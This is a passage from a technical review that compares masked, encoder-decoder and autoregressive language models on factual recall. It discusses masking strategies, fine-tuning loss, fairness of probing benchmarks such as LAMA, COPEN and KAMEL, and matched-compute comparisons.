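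Prompting T5 in the same way as GPT-3 wouldn't make the comparison fair. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) notes that a T5 model trained only on span corruption has never read or had to write ordinary text without placeholders.

### Names or random words

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Influence of Masking Policies in Intermediate Pre-training*, compared hiding names with hiding random words. They trained BART-base for 100,000 more updates on the same Wikipedia text under each of several masking rules, then fine-tuned each version on the closed-book tests.

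| Further training | TriviaQA | Web Questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 26.2 | 23.7 |
| BART's own denoising | 22.9 | 27.2 | 23.9 |
| Random 15% of tokens | 22.9 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| One name or date per passage | 23.6 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| Likely TriviaQA answers | 24.7 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

Hiding names did best among the three fixed rules, but the differences were small. On TriviaQA, hiding names gained 1.8 points and random masking gained 1.1. On Natural Questions, hiding names led random masking by 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. It did use far fewer predictions, since it hides a single name or date in a 128-token passage, while random masking hides about 19 tokens.

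For the last row, Ye and colleagues trained a small network to find the parts of a passage that looked like answers to TriviaQA questions, and hid those. The network chose more proper nouns and rarer words than the rule for names and dates did. This method scored highest on TriviaQA but not on the other two tests, which suggests that the best words to hide depend partly on the test.

### Ten thousand passages

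In *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023) continued the pretraining of T5-small on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. A computer had generated 49,000 question-answer pairs from the same passages, four to eight per passage. They fine-tuned the model on 76% of the questions and tested it on another 14%. The model could therefore have learned the fact behind every test question during the continued pretraining.

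They hid 15% of tokens in three ways. The first was T5's ordinary random masking. The second hid named entities first and added random tokens if a passage had too few. The third hid groups of words that tend to occur together, a method from *PMI-Masking* (2020). It relies on pointwise mutual information, which for two neighbouring words $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log p(ab) - \log p(a) - \log p(b).$$

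Suppose "Princeton" is one word in 100,000, "NJ" is one in 50,000, and the pair makes up one in 200,000 word pairs. If the two words were independent, the pair would make up one in 5 billion. It occurs 25,000 times as often, so its score is about 10 and the program hides both words together. Longer groups need more care, because any three words that include "Princeton NJ" would score highly even if the third were unrelated.

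Each score is the average of five runs, and an answer counts only if it matches exactly.

| Further training on the passages | Correct answers (%) | Variation between runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.22 | ±0.55 | |
| Random tokens | 53.47 | ±0.82 | 2.25 |
| Named entities | 56.05 | ±1.71 | 4.83 |
| Words that occur together | 55.78 | ±0.62 | 4.56 |

Both ways of choosing which words to hide doubled the gain from random masking. The result for words that occur together is more reliable because it varied much less between runs.

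Wallat and colleagues think random masking does worse because it hides too many words that are easy to guess. If it hides "States" in "the United States", a model can fill the gap from the other two words without learning anything about the passage. If it hides a piece of "by the way", the missing word carries no information. When the whole name is missing, the model has to use the rest of the sentence, which is where the fact is. Allen-Zhu and Li explained GBERT's trouble with cities in the same way, and here the explanation led to a remedy that worked. However, hiding groups of words doesn't help with names such as Uganda, and *InforMask* (2022) criticises the method for overlooking single-word entities.

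The starting score of 51% is high for a very small model that had no further training on the passages. Questions about the same passage could fall on both sides of the split, so fine-tuning probably taught the model many of the answers. The masking experiments measure only the gain from further training on the passages.

### How much fine-tuning erased

Wallat and colleagues suspected that the gains were small because fine-tuning on questions overwrote what the model had learned from the passages. To test this, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

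$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of a parameter before fine-tuning, $F_i$ estimates how much that parameter mattered for predicting the passages, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn to answer questions, but the penalty discourages changes to the parameters that store the passages. Scores rose by 23.4% on average, or about 12 or 13 points. Training on alternating batches of passages and questions raised them by 26.8%.

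So the training after pretraining mattered several times more than the choice of hidden words, and the masking methods differed less once the penalty was in place. But the gains only indirectly measure what fine-tuning erased. In the invented biographies, mixing questions into pretraining also made facts much easier to extract, so the alternating batches may have taught the model to use its knowledge as well as keep it.

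Wang and colleagues measured the loss more directly with BART. They trained it on Wikipedia passages from SQuAD with random words missing, then hid the answers to SQuAD's questions and checked whether it could restore them. It restored 87% of the answers from 20 passages and 66% from 547, but only 4% from 6,020. After they fine-tuned the 547-passage model on questions, the share it restored fell from 66% to 2.4%.

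Some of the knowledge that seemed lost after fine-tuning was still in the weights, but the model no longer responded to a passage with gaps as it had before. With markers to distinguish passages from questions, a model trained on 160 passages could still restore 51% of the answers after fine-tuning, compared with 11% without them.

Even the knowledge that BART could restore was hard to use. With 547 passages, its answers exactly matched the correct ones for 2.3% of new questions. Teaching it to write out the relevant passage before the answer raised this to 4.6%.

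### The missing autoregressive comparison

Neither Ye and colleagues nor Wallat and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on the same passages. Their results show that better masking improves a denoising model, but not that it makes up for differences between model families. Next-word prediction already trains a model to predict every name and date, so hiding entities may mostly restore training that is lost with random masking.

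Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same SQuAD passages and questions as BART, in a very small experiment. Across test sets of 10, 93 and 306 questions, BART answered 11 correctly and GPT-2 answered 4. Both models failed almost completely, so the difference is weak evidence. Each passage also had only one wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2 trained under that condition stored facts it couldn't extract. The best evidence remains the "Did you know" study, where small T5 models beat larger autoregressive models on the same new facts, though the models' earlier training differed.

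All of these experiments concern facts. COPEN tested T5 and BART on concepts, but it used the versions Google and Facebook released and did not vary the masking.

### T5Gemma

Google returned to encoder-decoders in 2025 by converting existing autoregressive models. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) copied the weights of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, into both an encoder and a decoder. They removed the encoder's causal mask so that it could use context from both sides, and continued pretraining on up to 2 trillion tokens. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) did the same with Gemma 3. In the model names, "2B-2B" means an encoder and a decoder with about 2 billion parameters each.

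The table covers two closed-book tests and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In prefix prediction, the encoder receives the first half of a text and the decoder writes the second. UL2 is the mixture of denoising tasks described earlier.

| Model | Objective in conversion | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | | 60.1 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| 2B-2B | prefix prediction | 51.2 | 28.4 | 41.7 |
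| Gemma 2 9B | | 76.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| 9B-9B | prefix prediction | 75.2 | 43.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | | 39.8 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| 1B-1B | UL2 | 29.0 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | | 65.7 | 20.2 | 38.1 |
| 4B-4B | UL2 | 53.1 | 17.2 | 44.0 |

Results can safely be compared only within a family, because the two papers score Natural Questions differently. The same 2B-2B model gets 28.4 in the first and 15.1 in the second.

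Conversion made the models better at mathematics and worse at recalling facts, although it doubled their parameters. On TriviaQA, three of the four pairs lost between 9 and 13 points, and only the 9-billion-parameter model stayed nearly level. The smallest Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, also kept its score, which was only 14%. The losses occurred under both objectives, so the choice of hidden words can't be the only cause. The new training may have overwritten some facts, or the encoder may have been worse at looking them up. Pairing a 2-billion decoder with a larger, 9-billion encoder raised the TriviaQA score from 51.2% to 66.2%.

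The papers also compare the two objectives, but only on averages across many tasks. With Gemma 2, UL2 scored 50.1 against 49.7 for prefix prediction at 2B-2B, and 63.9 against 63.1 at 9B-9B. Prefix prediction had an advantage in those comparisons, because only its models were also trained by distillation, which teaches a model to match the probabilities that a larger model gave each token. The second paper used distillation with both objectives, and UL2 scored 40.2 against 38.8 at 1B-1B and 30.5 against 30.1 at the smallest size. Neither paper gives closed-book scores for each objective separately, and all of the converted models inherited their knowledge from next-word prediction.

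## Whether the tests treat the model types equally

All four views rely on comparing test scores between model types. The comparison is fair only if a test gives each type the same chance to show what it has learned, and several of the best-known tests don't. On COPEN's similarity task, for example, BERT's zero-shot lead over GPT-2 is 12, 3 or 1 points, depending on which words the testers score.

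### Three ways to score the same question

For each question in that task, Peng and colleagues wrote 21 sentences, each pairing the query entity (such as Inter Milan) with one of the candidates. The model's answer was the candidate whose sentence scored highest. They tried three ways of scoring: by the probability of the query entity's tokens, by the probability of the candidate's tokens, and by the whole sentence. Their main results give only each model's best score. These are the accuracies for all three rules, in percent, where guessing gives 4.8%:

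| Model | Query entity | Candidate entity | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 20.3 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| BERT-large | 22.3 | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.9 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.7 | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.9 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| BART-base | 14.4 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| T5-base | 15.2 | 7.2 | 10.3 |

The published gap of 12 points compares BERT's score under the query rule with GPT-2's score under the whole-sentence rule. BERT leads by 3.4 points when both models use the whole-sentence rule, and by 0.9 when both use the candidate rule. Under the candidate rule, GPT-2 medium scores slightly higher than BERT-large, and GPT-2 XL scores highest of all 16 models in the study.

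The query rule probably fails for GPT-2 because of word order. In "Inter Milan is similar to Pohang Steelers", a left-to-right model assigns a probability to "Inter Milan" before it reaches the candidate, "Pohang Steelers". That probability is the same in all 21 sentences, so it can't distinguish between the candidates. BERT can predict a masked "Inter Milan" from the candidate, and BART and T5 can use the candidate too because their encoders attend to the whole sentence. The scores fit this explanation. The five autoregressive models scored between 2.6% and 4.6% on the query rule, all below chance, and the other eleven scored between 11.6% and 24.8%.

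The query rule is probably the better test for models that can use it. Like COMPS, it compares the probability of the same words each time, rather than the probabilities of names that differ in length and rarity. So Peng and colleagues had a good reason not to make BERT use GPT-2's rule, but they could have let GPT-2 use BERT's rule by putting the candidate first in the sentence. BERT also leads by 7 points after fine-tuning, so part of its advantage on similarity may be real. But the zero-shot gap is a poor measure of that advantage.

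The scoring rule also changes the gap on the context task, where the model has to pick the right level of a concept chain. BERT leads GPT-2 by 5.3 points when each model uses its best rule, but by 0.3 when both are scored only on the concept's name.

The choice of questions can also favor one model type. Peng and colleagues removed questions in which the query and the answer share a word, such as Stanford University and the University of California. On 688 similarity questions of this kind, BERT scored 68.9% and GPT-2 scored 34.2%. Keeping them would have widened BERT's lead without showing that it knew more about concepts.

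### Lettered answers for T5

Peng and colleagues also tested T5 differently in linear probing, where it scored at chance on similarity. They gave the other models the same filled-in sentences as in the zero-shot test and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors. For T5, they put all the candidates into one input, labelled with letters, and trained only the last layer, which turns a vector into a word, to output the right letter.

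For T5 to succeed, its frozen layers would have to compare 21 candidates and record the letter of the best one in a single vector. The last layer can't make that comparison, and pretraining on filling gaps in ordinary text wouldn't teach the frozen layers to make it.

T5's results on the other two tasks support this explanation. The context task also used lettered options, and T5 scored between 24.6% and 27.0%, below the 27.7% expected by chance. In the property task, T5 had to answer "true" or "false" to one statement at a time, and its linear score of 66.9% was the best of the six base models. So T5's chance-level result on similarity probably reflects the question format, not a lack of conceptual knowledge.

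Linear probing is also unstable for some models. GPT-2 XL scored 7.8%, 15.0% and 10.1% on similarity in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

### Scoring the answer or the whole statement

BEAR scores the whole statement for each possible answer, whatever the type of model. This took BERT-base about four times as long as GPT-2, a model of similar size. Scoring only the answer's tokens takes much less computation for a masked model, but when Wiland and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell significantly.

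The reason is easiest to see in an autoregressive model. Call the words before the answer $b$, the answer $a$ and the words after it $c$. Then

$$\log p(b, a, c) = \log p(b) + \log p(a \mid b) + \log p(c \mid b, a).$$

The first term is the same for every possible answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the answer ends the sentence, there is no third term, and the two scoring rules give the same ranking. But suppose the answer is "Kampala" and the statement is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". Nothing comes before the answer, so scoring only the answer measures how likely a sentence is to start with "Kampala". Only the third term depends on Uganda, and this score leaves it out.

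A masked model can use the words on both sides of the answer, so it loses less evidence than an autoregressive model. It still loses the evidence from predicting "Uganda" from "Kampala". LAMA also leaves out this evidence because it scores only the answer.

Wiland and colleagues also compared adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens with averaging them. Averaging gave worse results because it favours long words. Suppose a model splits "souvenir" into three tokens with log-probabilities of −6, −2 and −0.1, and gives the single token "gift" −5. "Gift" has the higher sum (−5 against −8.1), but "souvenir" has the higher average (−2.7 against −5) because its later tokens are easy to guess from the earlier ones. COPEN's whole-sentence rule uses perplexity, which is based on such an average, so it may have the same bias.

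Even under a single scoring rule, results can depend on how the prompt is worded. BERT lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on capitals when the prompt was reworded to use "has its governmental seat in". (Wiland and colleagues put the drop at about 80%, but their own figures don't support that.) The new wording also moves the answer, here the country, from the end of the sentence to the beginning, so the unfamiliar phrase and the changed order could both have contributed.

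### Questions lost to the tokenizer

LAMA accepts only single-token answers, so a tester has to discard questions whose answers a model splits into several tokens. Wiland and colleagues calculated that, averaged over relations, this removes 31.73% of the questions for XLM-RoBERTa and 62.86% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa would lose about 90% of the questions on countries' capitals and every question on musical instruments.

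To compare several models, testers keep only the answers that are single tokens for all of them. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) did this for BERT and GPT, which reduced the number of questions from 34,039 to about 29,000. That is a loss of only 15%, although RoBERTa uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2. The two counts probably differ because this vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a space before it, and many names are single tokens only with the space. The number of usable questions would then depend on whether the test program includes that space.

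Restricting tests to single-token answers leaves questions that are not typical. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) point out in *KAMEL* that single-token answers are common words, so the answers to geographical questions tend to be countries and large cities rather than villages. The restriction may also favour BERT, since GBERT failed on longer names.

### Common answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how much of BERT-large's success on LAMA came from guessing common answers. They built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which covers the same 41 relations but has every answer to a relation occur equally often.

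| Percent of questions | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is one of the relation's five most common answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| BERT-large's answer is one of its own five most common answers | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| BERT-large is correct | 30.4 | 16.5 |

The correct answers were much more varied on WIKI-UNI, but BERT's answers were hardly more varied. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, so that BERT saw only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, its answers with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6, so the wording alone largely determined which answers BERT favoured.

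A prompt can also score higher without asking the question better. On LAMA, the handwritten prompt for where someone worked, "x used to work in y", scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3% on the same questions, even though it asks about something else. It did better because the places BERT favours after "was born in" happen to match the most common answers in the test.

Cao and colleagues conclude that masked models are not reliable stores of facts, but their results could also support a milder conclusion. BERT-large's 16.5% on WIKI-UNI is about ten times what it would score by always giving the most common answer. Part of the fall from 30.4% on LAMA may also come from harder questions, because WIKI-UNI's answers are evenly spread and so include more rare ones. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) likewise found that answering with whatever the prompt favours helps a great deal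 on LAMA but little on WIKI-UNI.

A skewed test can distort a comparison between model types, because a model scores well if its guesses are skewed the same way. BERT could easily have learned this skew from Wikipedia, which made up most of its training data.

### KAMEL

LAMA's fill-in-the-blank format suits masked models, while Kalo and Fichtel's test, KAMEL, suits autoregressive ones. KAMEL has 46,800 test questions on 234 relations, such as "What languages does Natalie Portman speak?" The model sees up to ten example questions with answers, then writes an answer to the test question. An answer can have any number of tokens, a question can have up to ten correct answers, and alternative names such as "USA" count. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it gives.

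The 13-billion-parameter OPT scored 52.90% on LAMA and 17.62% on KAMEL, both with ten examples. Part of this gap arises because KAMEL covers many more relations, but on the 40 relations that the tests share, OPT still fell from 52.90% to 23.99%. Kalo and Fichtel picked KAMEL's facts at random, so many are obscure. OPT scored 0% on questions about which places share a border, because most of them are about small municipalities. It almost never got a birth year right, and its answers were off by 59 years on average.

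KAMEL's answers are skewed too. OPT scored 93% on animal breeds because most of the animals are racehorses and therefore Thoroughbreds. Always giving the most common answer in KAMEL's training data scores 9.7% overall, not far below GPT-2 XL's 11.05%.

The number of examples in the prompt also affects the score. OPT scored 10.92% with one example instead of ten. Some of the improvement from adding examples may have little to do with recalling facts. Cao and colleagues found that examples taught BERT what type of answer to give, such as a city, but did not help it choose the right city.

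Kalo and Fichtel tested no masked models, so KAMEL can show that LAMA made autoregressive models look more knowledgeable than they are, but not whether BERT's score would have dropped more or less than theirs on the harder questions.

### Learned prompts

A handwritten prompt may happen to suit one model better than another. On LAMA's questions about which country something is in, BERT-base scored 31.4% when the prompt had a blank after "located in which country?" Adding "In" before the blank raised the score to 51.1%.

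Liu and colleagues avoided choosing words by learning the prompts. They froze each model and replaced the words around the subject and the blank with vectors, which they adjusted by training on other facts from the same relations. For GPT models they put all of these vectors before the blank. This removes the disadvantage they have with LAMA prompts that continue after the blank. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 29,000 shared questions:

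| Model | Parameters | Handwritten prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (masked) | 335 million | 33.5 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-large (masked) | 355 million | 22.1 | 53.5 |
| GPT-2 medium (autoregressive) | 345 million | 20.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-2 XL (autoregressive) | 1.5 billion | 22.8 | 54.4 |
| MegatronLM (autoregressive) | 11 billion | 23.1 | 64.2 |

With handwritten prompts, GPT-2 medium scores 13 points below BERT-large. RoBERTa-large, also a masked model, scores 11 points below it, so most of BERT's lead can't come from the masked objective. Learned prompts bring RoBERTa almost level with BERT but leave GPT-2 medium 8 points behind. GPT-2 needs more than four times as many parameters to match BERT-large, and the only autoregressive model that clearly beats it has 33 times as many. At equal size, the paper's results on facts show that learned prompts narrow the gap but don't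 close it, although the paper is sometimes taken as evidence that GPT models know as much as BERT once the prompt is right.

Learned prompts may also supply knowledge the model didn't have. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (*Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, 2021) developed a similar method that raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 48.6%. They then trained prompts for a BERT with random weights, which had no knowledge to recall. On a slightly reduced set of questions, the random BERT still got 19.9% right with learned prompts, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT.

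The prompts had picked up patterns in their training facts. A method that used no language model, and only counted which answers went with which words in the subject's name, got 24.6% of LAMA right. It learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. The wording of a prompt can have the same effect without such training. BERT completed "has the position of" with "bishop", the most common answer in the training facts, 9.5% of the time. Adding "a" to the end of the prompt raised this to 50.9%.

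Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into easy questions, which at least one of three models without real knowledge could answer, and hard questions, which none of the three could.

| Prompt for BERT-base | Easy (10,546 questions) | Hard (23,493 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Learned | 75.6 | 33.0 |

The learned prompts gained 34 points on the easy questions and 9 on the hard ones, so much of the improvement on LAMA probably came from the training facts. The gain on the hard questions suggests that learned prompts also help BERT recall more, although Zhong and colleagues caution that subtler patterns might explain some of those answers.

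WIKI-UNI offers another check, because a prompt gains little there by always producing a common answer. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023), Liu and colleagues replaced handwritten prompts with learned ones, which raised BERT-base's score on WIKI-UNI from 14.8% to 22.3% and RoBERTa-base's from 8.4% to 19.2%. RoBERTa's deficit fell from 6.4 points to 3.1, and to 1.3 with another way of learning prompts. The handwritten prompts had apparently underestimated RoBERTa more than BERT.

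All of these controls used masked models, so it is still unknown how much GPT's learned prompts gain from their training facts. The random versions of BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same, between 19.3% and 19.9%, which suggests that this gain hardly changes the ranking of those two. The 11-billion-parameter autoregressive model might gain more from the training facts than they do, in which case part of its 64.2% score would not be knowledge from pretraining.

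### What a fair test needs

BEAR comes closest to treating masked and autoregressive models equally. It also has fewer questions with more than one right answer than LAMA, which marks "Denmark" wrong if the listed answer for a country that borders Germany is "Poland". In samples checked by Wiland and colleagues, 35% of LAMA's questions had several correct answers available, compared with 11% in the larger version of BEAR.

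A fairer test would also include, for each relation, some statements that end with the answer and some that start with it, and the tester would score the two groups separately. If a gap between model types appeared in only one word order, the order would be a more likely cause than a difference in knowledge. Testers should also publish the results for every scoring rule they try, as Peng and colleagues did in their appendix, not only the best one for each model. If they use learned prompts, they should also train them for a random copy of every model, including the autoregressive ones.

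Even when a masked and an autoregressive model rank the same statements, they are scored by different measures, because the masked model's pseudo-log-likelihood is not a true probability. Masked diffusion models avoid this problem because they can fill in a statement one token at a time, in any order, and so give it a true probability. Ranking statements also doesn't test whether a model can produce an answer unaided.

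Encoder-decoders are the hardest to include. The natural way to test T5 is to put a gap where the answer belongs and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. This is the answer-only rule, which lowered scores on BEAR. Also testing T5 with the gap where the subject belongs would give it evidence closer to what BERT gets from a whole statement.

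## Whether the differences survive matched data, size and compute

Even a fair test can't isolate the effect of the objective if the models trained on different text. On BEAR, changing the training text moved scores much more than changing the objective did. Since 2022, several teams have trained models on the same data specifically to compare objectives. Most measured loss, fluency or performance on language tasks, all of which depend on much more than knowledge. The clearest matched test of factual recall favours next-word prediction, though part of its lead probably comes from the format of the test.

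### Three ways to match two models

Researchers can match two models on parameters, training tokens or computation. Matching parameters shows how much a network of a given size retains. Matching tokens shows how much a model learns from a given amount of text. Matching computation shows what a developer gets from a given compute budget.

Comparisons rarely match data, size and compute all at once. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues counted the operations needed to train each kind of model. Full attention takes about twice as many operations as attention under a causal mask. By their formulas, a masked diffusion model with 19 million parameters needs about 17% more operations per token than an autoregressive model of the same size, and one with 2.1 billion needs about 5% more.

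Equal tokens can also hide differences in how many predictions each model makes and how often it rereads the same text.

### Crossing architecture and objective at 5 billion parameters

In 2022, Wang and colleagues from the BigScience research collaboration ran the first large matched study. They compared three architectures: a causal stack, an encoder-decoder, and a "non-causal" single stack in which the words of a prompt attend to one another in both directions. They trained one model of each architecture on next-word prediction and another on T5's span corruption. For the encoder-decoder and non-causal models, next-word prediction began at a random point in the text, and the part before it served as the prompt.

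All six models trained on 168 billion tokens of web text with roughly equal compute. The single-stack models had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion. However, the number of tokens they had to predict differed greatly. With next-word prediction, the causal stack predicted every token and the other two architectures predicted about half. With span corruption, the models predicted only 18%.

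The researchers tested the models on two collections of tasks, one with 31 datasets and one with 11. The table gives average accuracy. The first column shows results from halfway through pretraining, the only point at which they report all six models without fine-tuning.

| Architecture | Objective | 31 datasets, no fine-tuning | 31 datasets, fine-tuned | 11 datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
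| Causal stack | next word | 42.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Non-causal stack | next word | 42.2 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | next word | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal stack | span corruption | 37.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal stack | span corruption | 37.7 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | span corruption | 34.6 | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Chance | | about 33 | about 33 | about 42 |

Before fine-tuning, next-word prediction gave the best results with every architecture. After fine-tuning on a large mixture of tasks written as prompts, the encoder-decoder trained by span corruption went from last place to first. It led by less than a point on the larger collection and by 5 points on the smaller one.

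The fine-tuning used 13 billion tokens, about 8% as many as pretraining. The reversal therefore probably comes more from the models learning how to respond to a prompt than from any change in what they knew. Span corruption never trains a model to continue a prompt, so the first column is likely to underrate the knowledge of the models in the lower half of the table. The fine-tuned scores can overrate knowledge, because they also reflect how well each architecture learns new tasks.

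Neither ranking measures factual recall. The larger collection includes two closed-book tests, TriviaQA and Web Questions, but the team reports only averages. A 15-point gap on both tests would move the average of 31 datasets by about one point.

The team also switched single-stack models from one objective to the other partway through training. A model first trained on span corruption needed 105 billion tokens of next-word prediction to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached after 168 billion. In the other direction, a model first trained on next-word prediction needed 30% as many tokens as one trained from scratch to reach the same span-corruption loss. So a good deal of what a model learns under one objective is useful under the other, but we can't tell from loss alone whether that includes facts.

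### Causal and masked models on the same text

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) matched their models more closely in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They trained causal and masked models with the same architecture at 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in the same order and without repetition.

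They fine-tuned the models in more than 15,000 runs to classify sentences, label names in a text, find answers in a passage and search for documents. None of these tasks tested recall of facts. Masked models generally did better, most clearly on classification and on finding answers, but causal models did at least as well at labelling names.

The timing of the masked models' lead is more relevant to knowledge. Causal models were ahead on classification and passage questions for the first 10,000 steps (about 24 billion tokens) of 42,000, and on search for the first 20,000. *Seq vs Seq* attributes this to masked training making fewer predictions. If facts follow the same pattern, a comparison made early in training would favour the causal model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained on next-word prediction for the first quarter of the steps and on masking for the rest, and got better results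 than with masking alone.

### A matched test of recall

The best matched pairs for studying knowledge are the Ettin models in *Seq vs Seq*, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and LightOn built for such comparisons. Each pair has an encoder and a decoder with the same number of parameters, training text and recipe, and only the attention and objective differ. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The largest trained on 667 billion tokens and the others on up to 2 trillion. The encoders predicted 30% of tokens for most of training and 15% at the end.

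The team tested all of them on TriviaQA, without passages or fine-tuning. The decoders generated their answers as usual, and the encoders used Samuel's method of generating text with masks.

The researchers also trained each finished model on up to 50 billion more tokens with the other objective, then tested it in the format that suits that objective. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

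| Parameters | Decoder | Encoder | Decoder, then masked training | Encoder, then next-word training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 150 million | 11.2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 400 million | 18.3 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 billion | 29.3 | 7.6 | 14.9 | 13.1 |

At 1 billion parameters, the decoder answered almost four times as many questions as the encoder. Samuel found a similar gap between GPT-3 and DeBERTa, but a difference in training text can't explain this one.

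The answer format could still explain the lead, and the last two columns help to check this. Of the two largest models that answered by filling masks, the one that started as a decoder scored 14.9% and the one with only masked training scored 7.6%. Of the two that wrote from left to right, the original decoder scored 29.3% and the converted encoder 13.1%. So in the same format, the model that started with next-word prediction still leads by a factor of about two. At 400 million parameters the lead is smaller, 7.7% against 6.4% with masks and 18.3% against 13.3% without them. At 68 million the converted encoder is level with the decoder.

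These ratios are rough because the extra training, which used the team's best text, may have taught the converted models new facts and may have overwritten old ones. The encoders had made fewer than a third as many predictions as the decoders by the end of pretraining. The comparison matched model size and text, but it can't show whether an encoder with three times the training would catch up.

The decoder had no consistent lead on multiple-choice questions. Up to 400 million parameters, the encoders did better on the science tests ARC and OpenBookQA. At 400 million they scored 35.6% against 33.6% on ARC and 38.0% against 34.4% on OpenBookQA. At 1 billion the decoder led on both by 2 to 3 points. Guessing gives 25%, so none of these models knew much science. The encoder that switched to next-word training also beat the ordinary decoder on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, by 37.0%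 to 27.0%. The decoder's large advantage in recall therefore appears when a model has to produce the answer itself.

*Seq vs Seq* also reports that encoders beat decoders on SciQ, another science test. This seems to be a mistake, because the decoders' scores for SciQ and a social reasoning test appear to be swapped in the table behind that claim. The largest decoder scores 93.8% on SciQ in another of the paper's tables, above the largest encoder's 64.5%.

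### One network with both objectives

Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained a single network, GPT-BERT, on both the masked and autoregressive objectives. A masked model normally predicts a hidden token at that token's own position, while an autoregressive model predicts it one position earlier. Charpentier and Samuel moved the masked predictions one position back, so that both tasks use the network's output in the same way. The tasks then differ only in their input and attention mask, and can be mixed in any ratio during training.

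GPT-BERT was an entry in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, which limited competitors to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. One of the challenge's tests, EWoK, measures basic knowledge of the world, including spatial relations and how physical objects behave, and random guessing scores 50% on it.

| Model | EWoK, 10 million words | EWoK, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' encoder | 48.9 | 51.9 |
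| Organisers' decoder | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner | 51.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-BERT | 54.6 | 58.4 |

The encoder and the decoder score too close to each other, and to chance, to show any effect of the objective, and their designs also differ. GPT-BERT's lead is clearer, but its training text was a new mixture that Charpentier and Samuel chose partly to supply more factual knowledge. When they trained on only one of its three sources, the EWoK score fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points. Removing one feature of the network or the training schedule changed the score by up to 0.9 points in either direction. It is therefore hard to estimate how much of GPT-BERT's lead of 2 to 4 points comes from the objective.

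Charpentier and Samuel ran a properly matched experiment, changing only the ratio of masked to next-word prediction. Their main results cover grammar, inference, predicting the last word of a passage, and loss. When models could use context from both sides, those trained mostly on masked prediction with a little next-word prediction did best. The final version used 15 parts masked to 1 part next-word prediction. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) likewise concludes that combining the objectives clearly beats using either alone, but its average covers mostly language skills.

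### Two ways to score a masked diffusion model

Researchers can compare masked diffusion models with autoregressive models at larger scale, because they can measure the loss of both on ordinary text. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2025) estimated that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times the compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss, a ratio called the *compute multiple*. Wang and colleagues (October 2026) argue that part of this multiple came from how Nie and colleagues scored the models.

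The usual score is the masked diffusion loss, the average over all the orders in which a model could fill in a text. If $\sigma$ is an order and $\sigma_i$ the position filled at step $i$, the score is

$$S_{\text{random}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma_i} \mid x_{\sigma_1}, \dots, x_{\sigma_{i-1}})\Big].$$

This is an upper bound on the true loss, so it makes the model look worse than it is. It also tests the model differently from how people use it. For "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", a random order may require the model to predict "Uganda" first, with every other word hidden. In use, the model starts with the position where it is most confident, so it can leave the hard words until others are in place.

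The exact score, which Turok and colleagues introduced in 2026 under the name DUEL, follows the model's own order:

$$S_{\text{exact}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma_i} \mid x_{\sigma_1}, \dots, x_{\sigma_{i-1}}),$$

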